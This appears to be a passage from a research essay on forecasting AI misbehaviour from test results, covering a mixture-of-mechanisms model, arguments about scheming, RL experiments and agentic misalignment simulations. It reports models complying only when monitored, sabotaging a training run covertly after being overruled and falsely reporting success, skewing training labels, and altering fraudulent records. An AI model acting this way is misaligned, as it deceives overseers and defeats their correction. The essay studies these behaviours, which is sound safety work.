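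The first factor is how often mechanism $m$ controls the model's behaviour in that situation, and the second is how often the model takes the action when $m$ is in control. If several mechanisms jointly determine an action, their combination must count as a separate mechanism so that exactly one term applies to each case.

Two hypothetical models each have a route that chooses an action based on whether the model recognises a test, and a habit that ignores the situation. The route always produces a safe action during a test, but only 20% of the time in ordinary use.

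| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the awareness-using route controls | 10% | 90% |
| How often the habit is safe | 95% | 55% |
| Safe actions under test | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Safe actions in ordinary use | 87.5% | 23.5% |

For model B, the test score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.955, and the score in ordinary use is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.235. The drop between the two equals the route's share of control multiplied by the change in its behaviour, which gives 8 percentage points for A and 72 for B. Even a thousand tests of the same kind, enough to measure each score to within about 1.3 points, wouldn't distinguish the two models.

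Suppressing the models' recognition of the test would separate them, because B's score would fall much further. If the route then acted as it does in ordinary use, the scores would be 87.5% and 23.5%. If the route stopped operating and the habit took over, they would be 95% and 55%.

The example keeps the route's share of control fixed, but ordinary use may contain fewer cues that activate it. If the route controlled only 30% of B's cases there, B would be safe 44.5% of the time. It also matters which cases the route controls. If A's 10% were exactly the cases in which an unsafe action would do serious damage, A would still be safe in 87.5% of all cases in ordinary use, but in only 20% of those high-damage cases.

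### What the arguments about scheming assume

*Scheming*, or *deceptive alignment*, means behaving well in training as a strategy for pursuing other goals later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that this is the default outcome of machine learning. It assumes that training is so varied that a model can succeed only by fully understanding what its developers want. In this scenario, the model first relies on rough proxies, such as heading for the right-hand edge of the screen in a game where the coin is always there. It then learns more about the training process than these proxies reflect, so it has information about what earns reward that it does not use.

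According to Hubinger, the easiest way for training to close this gap is to turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to use everything it knows about training, because performing well now protects its chance to pursue that goal later. Such a model is also simple to specify, since its goal doesn't have to match a complicated human one.

This story assumes that a model uses its knowledge of the situation in every decision. Hubinger holds that a deceptive model uses everything it understands about its training when choosing its actions, and cites grokking as evidence that training can converge on one exact solution. But some networks that learned modular addition kept their memorised answers alongside the general solution. A habit that already earns full reward on familiar tasks may survive in the same way.

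Hubinger accepts that the "clean" story is almost certainly false and that real models will probably be a mess. If training favours short computations on each input, he expects deception on some inputs and not others, because easy inputs don't need the extra reasoning. A model's honesty on easy test questions would then be poor evidence of its honesty on hard tasks.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and believe that doing well in training will bring power to itself or other AIs. For models with mixed motives, Carlsmith asks whether the model is "enough of a schemer to be scary". He expects the analysis of a pure schemer to apply to the scheming part of a mixed one.

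That leaves open how often the scheming part is in control. Carlsmith describes a model that follows its curiosity during most of its training, but pretends to be aligned whenever people ask about its goals or set up a test of them. Scheming would control its behaviour in few cases, but people would judge it by those cases. A mixture therefore makes constant scheming less likely without making a good test score more trustworthy.

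How much of the mixture survives depends on what Carlsmith calls *slack*, the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Clumsy habits can persist when there is a lot of slack, but when there is little, mixed motives can persist only if they all lead to nearly the same rewarded behaviour in training. Those motives can still lead to different behaviour outside training, such as when a model trained to collect gold coins first encounters a gold cupcake.

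Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make a weaker assumption. They acknowledge that language models don't reliably apply what they know in every context, but expect reward to narrow this gap, because a model that knows its own abilities and what its supervisors look for will do better on many training tasks. The main uncertainty is then how fast the gap narrows, and finding a mixture in today's models doesn't refute the argument.

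Ngo and colleagues also allow that a model may learn several goals, some of them good, but they doubt that the good ones will reliably prevent harm. For example, a capable model that aims to be honest and to make money may find schemes that fit its own idea of honesty but that people would call dishonest.

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model trained with standard methods, while some sceptics put it below 1%. The sceptics' case depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. They argue that a model learns from internet text what following directions and behaving ethically mean well before it has long-term goals. When developers later reward good behaviour, the easiest change is to make those concepts the model's goal. Gradient descent also makes only small changes, and a slightly longer time horizon earns no extra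 reward unless the model already understands its training. Understanding its training gives the model no reason to scheme unless it already has long-term goals.

The mixture gives reasons both for and against expecting a model to scheme. It weakens the assumption that a model which understands the intended goal will easily learn to act on it, because models can explain a rhyme scheme or a procedure and then fail to follow it. But it also gives sceptics a new argument against scheming, which requires several abilities to operate together. If awareness of training, a long-term goal and strategic reasoning each influenced half of all cases independently, all three would influence only one case in eight. They are unlikely to be independent, however, because one cue could activate all of them.

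### Can training give awareness more control?

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested what reinforcement learning (RL) does to a model that already has some of these traits. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open model, on invented documents and example tasks that gave it the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the examples showed the model behaving differently when someone was watching.

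They then trained it on tasks with a company rule that made it less helpful. A file showed whether someone was monitoring the session, and a policy document warned that breaking the rule could take the model out of service. Every RL episode was a monitored one. The reward therefore could not distinguish a model that always complied from one that complied only when watched. The researchers measured the gap between the model's compliance with and without monitoring:

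| Rule | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan to every customer | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip code checks for users on the free plan | 1 point | 61 points |
| Pass questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

If one route always produced compliance under monitoring and never without it, and monitoring had no effect on any other mechanism, the gap would equal that route's share of control. The gap varied between runs. One of the four code-checking runs ended with a gap of only 2 points, so the other three averaged about 81.

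The control model shows why the initial gap is a poor basis for a forecast. It had learned about tools and oversight but not the other traits. Before RL, its gap on the sales task was 35 points, compared with 10 for the main model. But it complied mostly because it was following the policy, while the main model's reasoning usually mentioned staying in service so that it could help more people. After the same RL, the control's behaviour depended somewhat on monitoring in one setting and not at all in the other two, so anyone comparing only the initial gaps on the sales task would probably have worried about the wrong model.

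This is good evidence that ordinary rewards can strengthen a conditional strategy that is already present. It is weaker evidence about whether such a strategy would arise by itself, which is what sceptics doubt, because the researchers chose the traits and picked wordings that brought out this motive. The control also received far less fine-tuning. In some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, and 20 steps of RL are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

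The strategy carried over to the other two settings in every combination, but not to a separate test in which the model has to report a recommendation that it be replaced. In that test, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before RL and in 4.5 to 11% afterwards. A forecast that holds for one kind of conflict may therefore fail for another.

### Remembered conclusions and longer reasoning

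A model that had to work out the case for scheming in every conversation would spend time doing so. If it kept reaching the same conclusion, training might lead it to store that conclusion and skip the reasoning. The strategy would then be a heuristic, such as "comply if there is a monitor".

Some critics doubt that gradient descent would store conclusions this way. They also argue that scheming takes more steps than one pass through a model's layers allows, since models can't multiply long numbers in one pass. Defenders reply that the inference scheming requires is much shorter than a long multiplication. If that inference can become a stored rule, the model's written reasoning would no longer reveal it, and the model might keep following the rule after the reasons for it no longer applied.

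The model in the monitoring experiment had not reached that point. After RL, its written reasoning included oversight as a reason for complying in 92 to 100% of monitored episodes, up from 2 to 26%. It still responded to the information about monitoring when the researchers moved it to a log file or a plain sentence in the prompt, so it had not just learned to react to one file name. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had not yet checked the classifier that labelled this reasoning against human judgements.

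A tendency can also grow while its visible signs in a model's reasoning stay about as common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier and a later version of a model from the same RL training. Visible signs of trying to please the grader were mostly about as common in the later version, but it reasoned more about how it was being evaluated. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that reward-seeking also increased and that the extra reasoning about evaluation distorted the visible signs. They base this partly on how RL usually works.

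Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to bring in what it knows. If a model had a 2% chance at each step of considering that it might be in a test, it would do so at least once in 18% of ten-step tasks and 87% of hundred-step tasks. But what the model considers may not determine what it does. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a reminder about which systems were permitted stopped the model much less often once it had taken a few more steps.

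### Inconsistent and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same questions many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance.

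Suppose a safe action counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, and a model is safe in a share $p$ of its runs on a task. Its error is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore $p$. A model that is safe in 95.5% of runs on every task has an error-incoherence of 95.5%. A model that is always safe on 95.5% of tasks and never safe on the rest has the same average score, but its error-incoherence is zero because it fails on the same tasks every time.

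Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were more inconsistent when they reasoned or acted for longer. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, runs that happened to be longer were more inconsistent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

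Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced inconsistency in most of them. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may help models notice and correct mistakes, so the effect of reasoning length varies. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing.

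Inconsistent results can also come from a systematic mechanism that is only sometimes in control. Suppose chance decides which mechanism controls each of model A's runs in ordinary use. The awareness-using route causes 64% of A's failures (8 of every 12.5), but the failures look like accidents because A's error-incoherence is 87.5%. If that route were pursuing a goal, most of A's failures would serve that goal.

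Averaging several runs reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. A majority vote over many runs would make A safe nearly every time and B unsafe nearly every time, because most of B's individual runs in ordinary use are unsafe. Voting is also impractical for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

### The simulations of summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional workplaces where one AI played the colleagues and controlled events. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a project to remove another model's ability to report on itself. According to the project's records, Gemini had objected and its manager had overruled it. In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the training run openly, the run would just be restarted. It replaced the training data with zeros, reported success, and admitted what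 it had done only when the manager asked directly.

Gemini sabotaged the project covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. In 12 of the 20 runs, it said the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the project covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the eight where it didn't mention a test, so mentioning a test hardly helped to predict covert sabotage. With so few runs, the true difference in the rate of covert sabotage could be tens of percentage points in either direction.

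Another experiment gives much stronger evidence that knowledge about training can drive an action. Claude Mythos Preview read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused an operator's request on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had followed the operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told that the "compliant" label would be used for that training instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

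Only the stated consequence differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused most of the 69-point change. If one route used this information and the rest of the model ignored it, that route must have controlled at least 69% of the calls in one of the conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 changed by a similar amount, from 74.4% to 3.3%.

The result also depended on the instructions. When Lynch and colleagues specified that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But in 75.6% of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose one. The model may still have acted on its knowledge of the consequence by refusing instead of giving a wrong label, which a forecast of wrong labels alone would have missed.

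Gemini had often sabotaged the research project, but it gave the wrong label in only 1.1% of calls. This shows that a model's behaviour in one scenario may be of little use for predicting its behaviour in another. It doesn't show that Gemini is a more reliable judge, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as morally important.

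Recognising a problem can also lead to opposite actions. In a fraud scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an AI assistant to help hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run, it recognised the problem and refused to send a misleading notice to investors. In another, it sent the notice, found more evidence, and then disobeyed the founder by warning the investors. Knowing that GPT-5.5 had recognised the fraud would not have been enough to predict which it would do.

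A model's stated intentions can be equally uninformative. In a whistleblowing scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 told a worried employee that it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. But it had already given her the evidence, and it later drafted the message she posted to researchers outside the company.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the failure rates they report are not estimates for ordinary use. Comparisons within one model are more useful, especially when the scenarios differ by a single sentence.

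### Which evidence improves a forecast?

Experiments that change only the situation improve a forecast most, because the resulting change in behaviour reflects both how much the relevant route controls behaviour and how differently it acts. The labelling experiment changed the situation with one sentence, and the monitoring experiment with one file. Forecasters still need to repeat such comparisons on the kind of work the model will do, since small changes in the instructions can change what it does.

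Suppressing an internal signal is useful when a model might recognise that a situation is staged. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of evaluation awareness raised its rate of blackmail from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore depended partly on those signals, unless the suppression damaged something else.

Some seemingly relevant evidence doesn't distinguish A from B. A probe might detect tests perfectly in both models, because both recognise them. Counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" measures how readily a model writes them, and RL can change that without changing the model's actions in the same way. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either, because models were poor at predicting when they would misbehave.

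A clean test record can also be weaker evidence than it appears. If a model never sabotages anything in 20 independent runs, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Two hundred clean runs would lower that limit to about 1.5%, which still allows up to about 15,000 cases in a million similar tasks. These limits apply to ordinary use only if the same mechanisms control the model's behaviour as often as they did in the tests, and act in the same way.
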